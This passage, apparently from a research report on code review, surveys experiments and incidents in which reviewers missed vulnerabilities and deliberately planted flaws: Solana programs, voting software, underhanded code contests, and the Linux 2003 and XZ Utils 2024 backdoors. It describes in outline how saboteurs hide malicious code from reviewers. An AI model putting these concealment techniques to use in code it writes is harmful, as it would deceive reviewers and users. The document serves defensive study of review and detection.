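Later researchers ran similar experiments on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that can hold and transfer money automatically. A vulnerability in a smart contract can let an attacker steal that money directly.

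In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) asked 35 developers for the Solana blockchain to review a small marketplace program but did not mention security. The program had three files of 60 to 140 lines, each with a different type of vulnerability. In one file, the program checked that an item belonged to a given user but not that this user had signed the request, so an attacker could accept any offer, however low, on the owner's behalf. Only 4 developers noticed the missing check, though 25 had rated themselves fairly or completely confident about explaining and preventing such flaws. Five developers reported a nonexistent vulnerability in the same file.

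Across all three files, 7 developers found at least one vulnerability, and none found them all. When asked whether the code was ready for release, 29 developers would have released at least one vulnerable file. As in Edmundson's experiment, experience did not help. The number of vulnerabilities developers found had practically no correlation with how many years they had been reviewing Solana programs or how many they had reviewed.

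These figures probably understate what a careful reviewer would find. Only five of the 35 developers pointed out any of the harmless faults that the researchers added as distractions, such as meaningless variable names, and five made no comments. Many participants were freelancers who received 50 dollars for the task. The result may therefore be due as much to superficial reading in general as to blindness to security.

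Reviewers did better in an earlier study, *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (2022), which asked them to look for security issues and possible improvements. Eight participants (28%) found both vulnerabilities, and 13 found neither. Six of the eight had formal training in writing smart contracts, while ten of the 13 had relied on informal sources such as YouTube.

Andreina and colleagues also searched all 6,324 programs then in operation on Solana for one of the three types of vulnerability, which only 2 of their 35 reviewers had found. Their automated tool found it in 14 programs, or 0.2%. They attribute this low rate largely to Anchor, a set of ready-made components that more than 88% of Solana programs use and that performs some of the necessary checks automatically. If they are right, the flaw is rare mainly because developers seldom get the chance to introduce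 it, so a low rate of defects in released software is not good evidence that reviewers are catching them.

### Attention, knowledge and recognition

Together, the experiments distinguish three reasons why a reviewer might miss a vulnerability. The easiest to correct is that the reviewer is thinking about something else. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 developers which issues they focus on in code review, only 9 mentioned security, though 111 said they always consider it once the questions turned to security. The first answer probably better reflects how developers normally review code, and it fits the poor results of the group without instructions.

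Reviewers may also lack specific knowledge, such as the fact that MD5 is unsafe. They can't learn this just by paying attention to the code, but paying attention might lead them to look it up. Three participants with checklists said that the list had prompted them to look for outside information about the algorithm. This may partly explain why the instruction helped so much with a flaw that many reviewers said they had missed because they lacked the knowledge.

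A third difficulty is that reviewers can miss a flaw that takes almost no specialised knowledge to see. Two thirds of them twice failed to notice the unchecked quantity, which allowed a negative number of days, even though they knew the second time that the code contained a vulnerability. Reviewers who found SQL injection often said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had met it before, whereas those who found the unchecked quantity more often credited a habit, such as checking all user input. Recognising a known attack is quick but does not help with unfamiliar ones. A general rule covers unfamiliar flaws as well, but the reviewer has to apply it to every input and then imagine what an attacker would do with that input.

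The lower figure matters more for limiting harm, because a company can train its reviewers to recognise SQL injection and use automated tools to search for it. The remaining flaws will tend to lack a familiar pattern, and a warning raised detection of such flaws only from 21% to 32%.

### How far the results carry over

The participants in both experiments by Braz and colleagues were volunteers who had found the study online and reviewed unfamiliar code on their own. Missing a vulnerability would have caused no harm. The researchers acknowledge that people may be more attentive when reviewing changes to their own projects. Specialists may also do better. While preparing the second experiment, the researchers asked two professional security engineers to review the code, and each found both vulnerabilities.

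Other conditions made the task easier than real work. The changes were short, and reviewers could see everything they needed on one page. Like Dunsmore's students, developers in Braz and Bacchelli's survey find it hard to spot interactions between parts of a program, in their case ones that affect security. They also mentioned third-party libraries, whose code they often cannot see during a review. The vulnerabilities in the experiment followed examples from a public catalogue, and nobody had disguised them as someone planting malicious code would.

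The two experiments had 296 participants but only four vulnerabilities, and the small number of vulnerabilities is the more serious limitation. The experiments are good evidence that instructions matter and that these four flaws differ in difficulty. But they don't reliably show that reviewers find 65% of SQL injections in general, since another injection might be spread over several files or look less like the textbook case.

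### Flaws that passed review in large projects

Researchers who studied review comments from open-source projects found that few concerned security. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on a collection of security reviews, reports that Di Biase and colleagues found that about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concerned security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) reports that Yu and colleagues examined 430,000 comments from open-source projects and found a share below 1%.

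These shares don't measure how often reviewers detect vulnerabilities. Reviewers might rarely comment on security because they miss vulnerabilities or because few changes contain any. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes in 267,046 review requests from ten projects, or about one in 650, but nobody knows how many others there were. Even searching with several methods leaves the total uncertain. Elder and colleagues applied two manual and two automated techniques to a medical records system of almost four million lines, and each technique found vulnerabilities that the other three missed.

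Chromium, Mozilla and Qt all require code review, but Paul (2023) notes in *Improving The Effectiveness Of Peer Code Review In Identifying Security Defects* that they still report many vulnerabilities after release. To find out what distinguishes successful reviews, Paul and colleagues had earlier compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups for comparison, and the second contains only defects that someone later discovered, so the 58% of reviews in this sample that caught a defect is not an estimate of how often reviewers catch such defects.

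*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) reports that, in that comparison, reviewers were more likely to have caught the defect in longer reviews and less likely to have caught it in changes that touched more directories. The second result is consistent with code being harder to follow when it is spread across several places. The first is harder to interpret, because finding a vulnerability may itself prolong a review while the code's author fixes it.

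Some field studies found that more reviewers help, but a study of Chromium by Meneely and colleagues contradicted them. Thompson and Wagner found that the number of reviewers made little difference across 3,126 projects, much as at Lucent.

*SeRe* reports that reviewers in Yu's data often raised race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and resource leaks, in which a program fails to release memory or files it no longer needs. They often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Race conditions and leaks can make a program crash or slow down even if nobody attacks it, so a reviewer concerned only with reliability has reason to look for them, whereas SQL injection causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

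## Flaws planted in voting software: two review experiments

As far as anyone knows, the vulnerabilities that reviewers missed at Chromium and Mozilla were honest mistakes. In the early 2000s, researchers at two American universities ran experiments to test whether reviewers could catch flaws that a programmer had hidden in voting software on purpose.

### Why voting machines raised the question

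After the ballot problems in the 2000 US presidential election, many officials turned to machines that record votes directly in electronic memory. A voter touches a candidate's name on a screen, and the software stores the choice. If the machine prints nothing, the voter can't see what it stored, and because the ballot is secret, officials can't check with the voter later. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, points out that nobody can meaningfully audit such records. Officials must rely on indirect evidence, such as canvassing before the election, machine tests and code reviews. Electronic machines accounted for 41% of US votes in 2006, according to *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a press release from Rice University.

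Voting software also gives people a strong motive to cheat. The same program runs in many places, so one bribed programmer could affect a large number of votes. An employee of Science Applications International Corporation, which had reviewed the software of the manufacturer Diebold, said it would be easy to hide malicious code among its more than 50,000 lines, and put the chance that nobody would find it at 99.9%. Researchers could test this opinion on a smaller program.

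### Hack-a-Vote

Dan Wallach and colleagues at Rice wrote Hack-a-Vote, a simple voting program of about 2,000 lines, and used it in a graduate course on computer security in 2003. Each voter types in a four-digit PIN, chooses a candidate in every race and confirms a summary. When the election closes, the program shuffles the votes, counts them and saves them. Without the shuffle, anyone who had watched people leave the polling station could match voters to ballots.

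Twelve students worked in pairs. In the first phase, they played developers whom a criminal organisation had paid to rig an election without getting caught. They had two weeks to alter the program and could use any attack that could plausibly ruin or bias an election. In the second phase, they played independent auditors, and each pair had a week to find security threats in the programs that two other pairs had altered.

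The attacks fell into four classes. The first changed the result by altering or adding votes. The second defeated the PIN check, so that a person could vote more than once or end the election early. The third let someone work out who had cast which ballot, and the fourth shut down part of the system. Several pairs anticipated how officials would test the machine and wrote flaws that would stay inactive during a short trial.

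Between them, the two auditing pairs found all but one of the planted flaws. Both pairs found about two in three. The missed flaw belonged to the last class and could cut a voting terminal off from the console that checks PINs. This is less worrying than a silent change to the count, because voters would notice that the terminal had stopped working. But it could still tip a close election if someone used it only in neighbourhoods that favour one party.

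The researchers did not publish the total number of flaws, but they describe more than a dozen. Suppose there were 15, with 10 found by both pairs, 4 by only one pair, and 1 by neither. Each pair would then have found 12 on average (80%), and the two pairs together 14 (93%). Those rates are high compared with the earlier experiments. Andreina's Solana developers, for example, mostly found nothing in programs less than a tenth as long.

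However, auditors sometimes noticed a flaw without understanding what it did. One such flaw could make a candidate disappear from the final count, although a mistake in the planted code may have made its purpose harder to work out. Whether this counts as detection depends on how others respond to the auditor's report. If an auditor reports that a few lines look odd, someone may remove them. But a manufacturer who wants the machine approved could reply that the lines are clumsy and harmless, and the auditor would be unable to show otherwise.

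The students had several advantages over professional auditors of a real voting machine:

- They knew the original program, so they could compare the altered version with what they remembered.
- The code was short, clean and well commented. Diebold's was at least 25 times as long.
- Nobody could make drastic changes, such as rewriting a major part of the program.
- They knew that the other pairs had tried to plant something, and had just spent two weeks thinking about how to do it themselves.

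They also had handicaps:

- They had one week for two programs, and other courses to attend.
- They were students rather than full-time auditors.
- They could not put the altered program next to the original. A standard tool for comparing files would have listed every changed line at once.

Wallach's team banned this comparison because auditors of a real voting system might have no such trusted reference.

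The exercise became a regular part of the course. Five years later, Wallach said in *Hack-a-vote* that students "will often, but not always, find the hacks". He doubted that the official certification of real voting machines would catch flaws planted on purpose, because the machines' software is much larger and more complex.

### When some of the programs are clean

In a similar course in 2004, the computer scientist Avi Rubin had students decide whether a program was honest, which auditors in Hack-a-Vote never had to do. Technology Liberation Front's *hiding bad code is easy finding it is hard* (2006) reproduces a long account of the course from Rubin's book *Brave New Ballot*. Each group of students built its own voting machine and then prepared an honest version and a rigged one. In the last third of the term, each group examined three machines from other groups. One was honest, one was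 rigged, and the third could be either, but the students did not know which was which.

Many groups hid code that nobody detected. Some groups found malicious code, one of them almost by accident because the programmers and auditors had used incompatible compilers. Rubin concluded that hiding code is much easier than finding it.

Rubin's account contains no counts, so the success rates at the two universities can't be compared directly. His students seem to have had more trouble than Wallach's, probably because they had never seen an honest version of the programs they were reading and could stop searching at any point and conclude that the machine was clean. Both conditions also apply to real auditors, though they would have more time.

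### Pvote

Both courses relied on students. In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a smaller experiment with experienced reviewers and a program they had made about as easy to review as they could. Yee had written the 460-line program, Pvote, to show how simple voting machine software could be. The reviewers also received an assurance document detailing why the authors believed Pvote was secure and free of bugs, and they could question the authors in person.

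As part of this review, Yee and Wagner planted three flaws in a region of 100 lines. They showed reviewers the region and told them it contained at least one flaw. Wagner described the rules when he published a reconstruction of the altered code as a puzzle for other programmers, and a Financial Cryptography blog post, *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), reproduces his description. Yee and Wagner warned reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. But to save time, they promised truthful answers to any factual question that reviewers could have settled mechanically or from an independent source, such as how a feature of the programming language works.

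Wagner says they deliberately chose a flaw that would survive logic and accuracy testing. In this common procedure, officials cast some ballots before an election, usually with at least one vote for every candidate, and check that the machine counts them correctly. Reviewers would therefore have to find the flaw by reading the code.

The reviewers found two of the three flaws. After about 20 hours of combined work, they had not found the one the authors had rated as hard.

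This result is more worrying than the one flaw that escaped Wallach's students, because the reviewers had nearly every advantage. The region would fit on two or three printed pages. The authors had designed the rest of the program to be secure and verifiable, and only afterwards looked for places to hide flaws. A dishonest manufacturer could design the whole program around the hidden flaw from the start, and would probably not tell auditors where to look.

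Before publishing the puzzle in 2013, Wagner removed part of the assurance document because it contained the unaltered code. As at Rice, anyone comparing the two versions would have found the flaw quickly.

### Fatigue, trust and knowing that a flaw exists

Yee's reviewers described three influences on their work: fatigue, trust in the author, and the knowledge that there was something to find.

Fatigue also affects ordinary code review, but it may matter more in a search for planted flaws. A reviewer looking for mistakes can concentrate on code that seems careless or complicated, while one looking for sabotage must be equally suspicious of lines that seem fine. A manager can add rest breaks or reviewers, but each new reviewer has to learn the program before helping.

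The reviewers also found that they had trusted Yee, the program's author, more than they should have, even though he had told them not to. This was hard to avoid because talking to him was the fastest way to learn how the program worked, and under the agreed convention most of his answers were true. But even an author who honestly answers only factual questions influences what reviewers think about and which parts of the code they regard as settled. An assurance document can have a similar effect, since it presents the program as its author wants people to see it.

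Some reviewers would have liked more distance from the author. Hiding the author's name is one way to create it, and Google has tried this to reduce bias against particular groups of programmers. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues removed authors' names from 5,217 reviews by 300 Google engineers. The engineers still guessed the author correctly in 77% of normal reviews. They did so in only 5% of reviews that check whether code follows the company's conventions for a programming language, for which Google picks a certified reviewer at random from a long queue.

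Choosing reviewers who don't work with the author therefore seems to protect anonymity better than deleting the author's name, but outsiders know less about the program. The engineers also found that anonymity made it harder to talk directly with the author, and such conversations helped the Pvote reviewers learn the code quickly.

Knowing that a flaw existed helped the Pvote reviewers keep searching. Auditors of a real program usually don't know whether one exists. After several days without finding a flaw, they can't tell whether the program is clean or they have missed something, and they are likely to stop when they run out of time or money. The Pvote reviewers had a milder version of this problem after finding a flaw, because they knew only that there was "at least one" and couldn't tell whether to continue.

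A manager could restore some of the motivation by planting flaws in every program before review, so that reviewers always know there is something to find. This would help against sabotage only if the planted flaws were as well disguised as an attacker's and someone wrote new ones each time.

### Minutes per line

Twenty hours for 100 lines is 12 minutes a line. Yee calculated that this kind of effort would take ten person-years for a program of 100,000 lines, which is the same rate if a person works 2,000 hours a year.

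The table compares this with Fagan's inspections and with a large review of real voting software. In the summer of 2007, California had researchers examine the systems of three manufacturers. *California voting systems code review now released* (Blaze, 2007) describes how Blaze's group, which included Yee, read the software of Sequoia Voting Systems. The Hack-a-Vote row assumes that each student spent 20 hours on the audit, which is probably generous. The Sequoia calculation assumes that each of the eight reviewers worked 80 hours a week for eight weeks.

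| Review | Lines | Total reviewer time | Time per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pvote, marked region | 100 | about 20 hours | 12 minutes |
| Fagan's inspection, team of four | 1,000 | 59 hours | 3.5 minutes |
| Hack-a-Vote, one pair | 4,000 | 40 hours (assumed) | 36 seconds |
| Sequoia, team of eight | over 800,000 | at most about 5,100 hours | 23 seconds or less |

At the Pvote rate, the Sequoia software would have taken 160,000 hours. Eight people would have needed ten years.

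The California team nevertheless found serious weaknesses in less than two months, as did the teams that read the other two systems. Blaze was struck by how ordinary most of the flaws were, such as unchecked inputs, unprotected connections and encryption keys that never changed. He could not explain how the systems had passed certification. A quick review can show that a program is insecure, because a few confirmed flaws are enough. Yee's estimate concerns the different task of showing that no serious flaw remains.

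Even for that task, ten person-years may be too low. The estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to length, but a longer program has more parts that can affect one another, and Dunsmore's students had the most trouble with defects that involved such interactions. The Pvote reviewers also knew which 100 lines to search. Most importantly, the review that Yee scaled up missed one of three flaws, so a ten-person-year review of the same quality could not be expected to find every flaw.

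Ten person-years is not an absurd amount of work for software that decides national elections. The practical obstacle is that manufacturers change their software, and after each change reviewers would have to examine at least the changed code and everything it affects. Rivest also notes that election authorities have little money for testing software, and concludes that they effectively cannot be certain about a complex program.

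### Most flaws found, and one enough

The two experiments can be read favourably, since reviewers who took the possibility of sabotage seriously found most of the flaws that others had tried to hide. Students given a week did this in programs of 2,000 lines. A programmer considering a bribe would face a good chance of discovery, and might decline.

The samples are too small to give a precise estimate of how likely reviewers are to find a planted flaw. If reviewers find two of three flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 9% to 99%. For 14 of 15, the assumed result for two pairs at Rice, it runs from 68% to nearly 100%. Both calculations treat the flaws as a random sample from a larger set, but a dozen students devised the flaws at Rice, and two researchers picked three of differing difficulty at Berkeley. Skilled attackers may hide flaws better than the students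 did. Wheeler's *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* mentions contests in which programmers write malicious code that passes visual inspection.

An average detection rate is also the wrong figure for judging an attack, because an attacker who can tell easy flaws from hard ones will plant a hard one. Yee and Wagner could tell them apart, since the one flaw they had rated as hard was the only one the Berkeley reviewers missed. For an attacker with their judgement, the relevant detection rate from Berkeley is zero out of one hard flaw.

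An attacker can improve the odds further by planting several flaws. If two pairs of auditors together have a 93% chance of finding each flaw, and the attacker plants five, the chance that at least one survives is about 29%, assuming each flaw is found or missed independently. Finding the others should arouse suspicion, and a careful client would then reject the program. But this protection works only if the flaws are recognisable as sabotage. In software like Sequoia's, a planted flaw could pass for another elementary mistake, and the manufacturer would just repair it. Blaze remarks that the software had so many accidental weaknesses that deliberate ones would have been largely unnecessary.

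The two experiments give conflicting evidence on the value of extra reviewers. At Rice, a second pair evidently caught much of what the first pair had missed, but at Berkeley, several experienced reviewers overlooked the same flaw.

### Checking the result instead of the program

Voting researchers concluded from this that they should stop relying on review. Wallach's team recommended that machines print each vote on paper for the voter to check, so that officials could count the paper if they doubted the software. Rivest, whose maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system", turned the idea into a general requirement called software independence. A voting system meets it if an unnoticed software error cannot cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome.

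A common example is a paper ballot that the voter fills in by hand and a scanner counts. Even if the scanner's program contains many planted flaws, officials can count a random sample of ballots by hand and compare the results with the scanner's. The sample only has to be large enough to have a reasonable chance of revealing an error that would change who won, even if it misses other errors. People who can't read code can take part in the check.

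Rivest considers several alternatives and finds them weaker. Officials could set aside some machines on election day and test them under realistic conditions, but an accomplice posing as a voter could signal to the software that it is in a real election. Running two systems from different manufacturers side by side would be hard to arrange, and both might be faulty. Officials might also confirm that a machine runs exactly the version authorities certified, but that version may be flawed.

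The paper record does not guard against everything. A program could influence voters by displaying one candidate's name slightly more brightly, and the paper would record the choices they then made. The record also helps only if officials use it. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that some US elections still relied on paperless machines.

Software independence limits the damage from a flaw even if nobody finds it, as a mechanical valve does for a boiler's control program. It suits elections because the result is a simple fact that people can establish in a second way before the winner takes office. Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election, as they can by counting paper ballots. When a program controls a boiler or an aircraft, a record that reveals the error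 afterwards comes too late for anyone already harmed.

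## Contests in writing innocent-looking malicious code

Underhanded code is source code that looks innocent but does something harmful. Wallach's and Rubin's students wrote it as coursework, and since 2004 other programmers have written it for contests. The contest entries are public, so researchers can use them to test methods of finding hidden flaws.

### Miscounting votes on one day

In October 2004, *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* (Horn, 2004) invited programmers to submit code that appears to count votes correctly but does not. The official rules, in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004), set a very simple task. The program had to read a string of letters, each representing a vote for Kerry, Bush, Nader or someone else, and print the totals. It also had to favour one candidate, either always or only on 2 November, the day of that year's presidential election.

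The rules required programs of the second kind to count correctly in a trial run on 1 November. Judges would then read all the programs and run the one that looked most correct. If it miscounted, it would win the prize, a CD of a computer game. Otherwise, the judges would move on to the next program.

### The Underhanded C Contest

One of Horn's entrants, Scott Craver of Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest the following year. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Entrants wrote in C, which gives programmers close control over memory and many chances to misuse it. In the contest's *FAQ*, Craver recalls being impressed that even a short program for counting characters could pass every test before a chosen day and fail on that day.

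The task changed each year. In 2009, entrants had to write a program for routing airport luggage that misrouted a bag when its record contained a harmless-looking comment. In 2014, they had to write a surveillance program that warned the people it monitored.

According to the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2015 Challenge* (2015), short, readable programs earned more points, as did flaws that would pass for honest mistakes if found. Visual tricks, such as a letter that resembles a digit, counted as much as technical ones. Entrants explained their flaw in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without help.

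Craver set the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead is real. A radiation scan would show this, but it would also reveal secrets about the design. They therefore agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference scan and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that the host country could obtain a "yes" for a fake warhead, while the program still rejected other objects that didn't match.

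*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that more than 40 people entered. About a third used the same trick, in which a calculation with no defined result passes the final test. Few of these entries made the shortlist. Many lacked a safety check that any C programmer would expect, or needed conditions that a host country could not realistically arrange.

Linus Åkesson won with a program of about 60 lines. Two of its files used the same name for number types of different sizes, so one part misread the data it received from the other. The program therefore ignored half of the scan and blurred the differences in the rest, and a country could remove most of the plutonium and still pass. Apart from this mismatch, the program performed a standard comparison correctly.

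The 54-line winner of the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* also contained two files that gave different sizes for the same number. The 2007 winner misdescribed a standard function defined elsewhere. A reader who checks one file at a time finds nothing wrong in any of the three. Dunsmore's students had the same difficulty finding accidental defects.

After the 2015 contest, the Nuclear Threat Initiative said in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control software. Its vice president for scientific affairs warned that a program like Åkesson's could let states take credit for disarmament they had not carried out.

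### Contests for other languages

Programmers organised similar contests for JavaScript, the language of web pages, in 2015 and for Solidity, a language for smart contracts, in 2017, 2020 and 2022. The Underhanded Crypto Contest, for flawed encryption, ran from 2014 to 2018. It began after Caudill asked online whether anyone would be interested (Caudill, 2015, *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest*). An Underhanded Rust Contest opened in late 2016 but never published any entries.

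The organiser of the JavaScript contest noticed that several entrants had put a link to a programmers' help site beside strange code. Reviewers are used to seeing such links as explanations for unusual code, and the organiser admitted being more likely to skip over code with a good comment above it. There was a similar worry at Cisco about explanatory notes written by honest authors.

### What a winning entry proves

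A winning entry shows that someone can write a short program whose flaw careful readers miss. The clearest case is the 2022 Solidity contest, whose eight judges included professional security auditors and knew that every entry contained a flaw. Heintel (2022) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* that none of them found the winner's flaw before opening the file that explained it.

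The winning program ran a currency exchange. Customers were supposed to have seven days to withdraw their money before a fee increase took effect. The delay failed because Solidity carries out the parts of one kind of statement in an unexpected order, so the operator could immediately set any fee and empty the exchange. The language's manual describes this behaviour, but programmers rarely need to think about it. The judges did find seven lesser weaknesses, any of which an auditor might have reported. One judge wrote that a good test would certainly have exposed the flaw, as would a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs.

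Craver (2015), *2014 Winners*, describes a similar experience from 2014, when he stared at an extremely short and readable entry without finding the flaw. The flaw was in another function, which the entrant had left out and described only in a comment, so the code Craver was reading contained no error. The missing function downloaded the profile picture of anyone under surveillance from an address that the person could choose and monitor.

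The contest results do not give a detection rate. Judges reward entries for deceiving them, so their failure to spot the winner's flaw is partly a result of how they chose the winner. The organisers did not publish how many of the other flaws each judge found or how long the judges spent looking. The entries also included no honest programs, so nobody could count false alarms. Measuring a detection rate requires an experiment like Hack-a-Vote or Pvote.

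Even so, a single example is enough to show that a competent person can read a short, clear program and find nothing wrong when it is unsafe. Craver concludes that programmers need more code review.

### Wheeler's test of simple countermeasures

In a 2020 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, David Wheeler examined whether simple precautions could expose underhanded code. He used the entries to Horn's contest, whose organiser had published every judged program, while the Underhanded C Contest had published mainly its best entries. Two of the programs in Horn's contest were Wheeler's own.

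He first had to find the flaw in each program, using Horn's one-line explanations as a guide. Four of these explanations were wrong, misleading or inconsistent with the published code. He left out one program that seemed to contain no attack, leaving 40. Evidently, a person can misidentify the flaw in a short program even when they know it is malicious and have a hint about why.

Entrants relied on five well-known weaknesses of C in 25 of the 40 attacks: confusion between similar characters, misuse of macros (abbreviations that the compiler expands before translating the program), access to memory outside the intended area, code disguised as a comment, and confusion between the symbols for setting and comparing values. Honest programmers make some of the same mistakes, so tools for catching them already existed.

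Wheeler then chose five countermeasures and worked out which attacks each would expose. The counts below come from his entry-by-entry analysis.

| Countermeasure | Attacks exposed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Compiler warnings about dubious code | 15 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 |
| A ban on names that resemble digits | 8 |
| A tool that detects improper memory access while the program runs | 5 |
| Coloured display and automatic reformatting, to reveal code posing as a comment | 2 |
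| At least one of the five | 30 (75%) |

Nine attacks appear in two rows, so the rows add up to more than 30. Of the ten remaining attacks, Wheeler judged that six would look suspicious to a reviewer, for example because of pointless repetition. The compiler should have warned about a seventh but didn't because of a bug, which he reported. Only three attacks (7.5% of the total) were neither suspicious nor detectable by the five measures, and he believed further compiler warnings could catch those too.

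The countermeasures worked better on entries that did not look suspicious. Wheeler's table marks 15 of the 40 entries as suspicious in appearance. The countermeasures expose 9 of those 15 (60%) and 21 of the other 25 (84%). The compiler warnings pointed to the flaw in both of the contest's winners.

The total of 30 is partly an estimate, however. Wheeler ran the compiler on every program, but for the other four measures he mostly used his knowledge of the flaw to judge whether they would work. He therefore demonstrated automatic detection of 15 attacks, or 38%, and the other 15 depend on his judgement. He also chose the measures after studying the entries. He acknowledges that this might seem unfair, but says he only wanted to show that a small set of general measures can often detect underhanded code.

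A more serious problem with applying the 75% figure is that the entrants were not trying to defeat these measures. They wrote for compilers available in 2004, while Wheeler used a much later version with more warnings. An attacker today can run the same public tools privately and revise the code until they report nothing. Craver's scoring already encouraged this, because entries earned more points if they still looked innocent in a coloured display. Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some countermeasures secret so that attackers cannot test their code against all of them.

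Wheeler's study also does not measure false alarms. The compiler correctly warned about unrelated mistakes in many of the programs, but he did not count these warnings as detections, since a developer might fix the mistakes and leave the attack in place. He could tell which warnings were relevant because he knew where the flaw was. A reviewer who did not know, and who had a long list of warnings about a large program, would have to investigate each one.

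Wheeler argues more broadly that an attacker's code must do a specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. Each countermeasure removes some of the ways of doing both, and it need not be perfect if the risk of exposure discourages people from trying. Reviewers would also have fewer visual tricks to look for and more time to understand what the program does.

He suspects that practice also helps, because he found the attacks easier to spot as he went along. But the programs were in order from hardest to easiest, which could explain the improvement.

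### Encryption and the need for specialists

Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest instead exploited highly technical weaknesses in the encryption methods themselves, against which Wheeler's countermeasures are of little use. A program can follow every rule of good style and compile without a warning, yet use an encryption method that an expert knows how to break. Wheeler concludes that specialists must review such software in depth.

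This is sensible advice, but the judges of the 2022 Solidity contest were specialists too, and they missed a flaw that depended on a documented feature of the language.

### How Solidity's designers responded

A language's designers can remove a trick so that reviewers no longer have to watch for it. In the 2017 Solidity contest, many entrants gave their own variables the same names as built-in features of the language, so a reader would assume that a familiar name had its usual meaning when it didn't. As Wheeler recounts, Solidity's developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest. The developers learned from the entries that the warnings did not cover every case, and they continued to refine the language and its compiler.

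Another common trick in 2017, which was harder to prevent, was to send money to a smart contract without triggering the code that records payments, so that the contract's records no longer matched its balance. Christian Reitwiessner, who led Solidity's development, thought this would be difficult to fix through the language. The language's designers could at least document the danger for reviewers.

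The 2020 winner made the code on the screen differ from the code that the compiler read. The program was supposed to delay any upgrade by a month. Its author used invisible characters, meant for languages written from right to left, to change the order in which part of a line appeared. Reviewers saw the day and the month in the correct order, but the program had them swapped, so an upgrade could take effect much too early. Careful reading could not have revealed the swap, because the screen showed the wrong text. In Heintel (2020), *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest*, Reitwiessner proposed that Solidity forbid such a change of direction from continuing beyond the end of a comment. He also wanted makers of code editors to make the change visible.

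### The Linux kernel in 2003

Contest entrants have to get past a reader. Two attackers who targeted widely used software found ways to avoid most of the reading.

In November 2003, someone tried to plant a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers. The developers kept the master copy of the source code in one system and a second copy in another, for people who preferred that system. The attacker broke into the server with the second copy and added two lines that looked like a routine check for invalid options. As Wheeler notes, the lines contained one equals sign where a comparison needs two. The code would have made the user the administrator instead of checking whether the user already was.

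Compilers can warn about this confusion, and the warning exposed two of the entries in Wheeler's study. It would not have exposed the Linux change, because the attacker wrote the line in the form programmers use to tell the compiler they are setting a value on purpose.

A comparison of the two copies caught the attack. Larry McVoy, whose company ran the system that held the master, found that the second copy contained a change with no counterpart in the master and no record of approval. Developers then read the two lines and soon worked out their purpose, so code review explained the attack only after the comparison had detected it. The comparison would have revealed any unauthorised change, however well disguised, because the developers had a trusted reference.

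### XZ Utils in 2024

The attacker who hid a backdoor in XZ Utils had permission to change the software. XZ Utils is a set of programs and a library for compressing data, and most versions of Linux include it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, gained the trust of its sole maintainer, and became a maintainer too. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with the backdoor, which on some systems would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

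Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like damaged samples for testing compression. The instruction that activated it was in the package that Jia Tan released, but not in the public source code that other developers would normally read. A reviewer could have read every line of that source code without seeing how the attack worked.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of other software, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He also remembered odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the delay to the XZ library and described the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then, the altered versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux, such as those of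 Debian and Fedora, but not most servers.

Freund first noticed a problem while watching the program run, and then had to read code to work out what he had found. By then the backdoor had passed review and was in use, although on relatively few machines. It might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had run faster.

A comparison like the one in 2003 would have been less decisive here. The released package differed from the public source code, but such packages usually contain extra files that the maintainer's tools generate, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. Neither version could serve as a trusted reference either, because Jia Tan controlled both.

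## Chips: hunting design flaws and comparing silicon with its layout

In 2003, Linux developers caught a planted flaw because they had a clean copy of the code to compare it with. Chip reviewers can make a similar comparison once a factory has made the chip, by checking it against the design piece by piece. While engineers are still writing the design, reviewers have no such reference and must search for flaws without knowing what they look like. Researchers have planted flaws at both stages and counted how many the reviewers found.

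### From design code to silicon

Engineers describe a new chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code resembles a program, but it specifies a circuit by stating which values the chip stores and how they change with each tick of its clock. Engineers divide the code into modules, each with its own function. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018) puts the average module at several hundred lines. The code for a system-on-chip, which combines a processor with other functions on one piece of silicon, can easily reach 100,000 lines.

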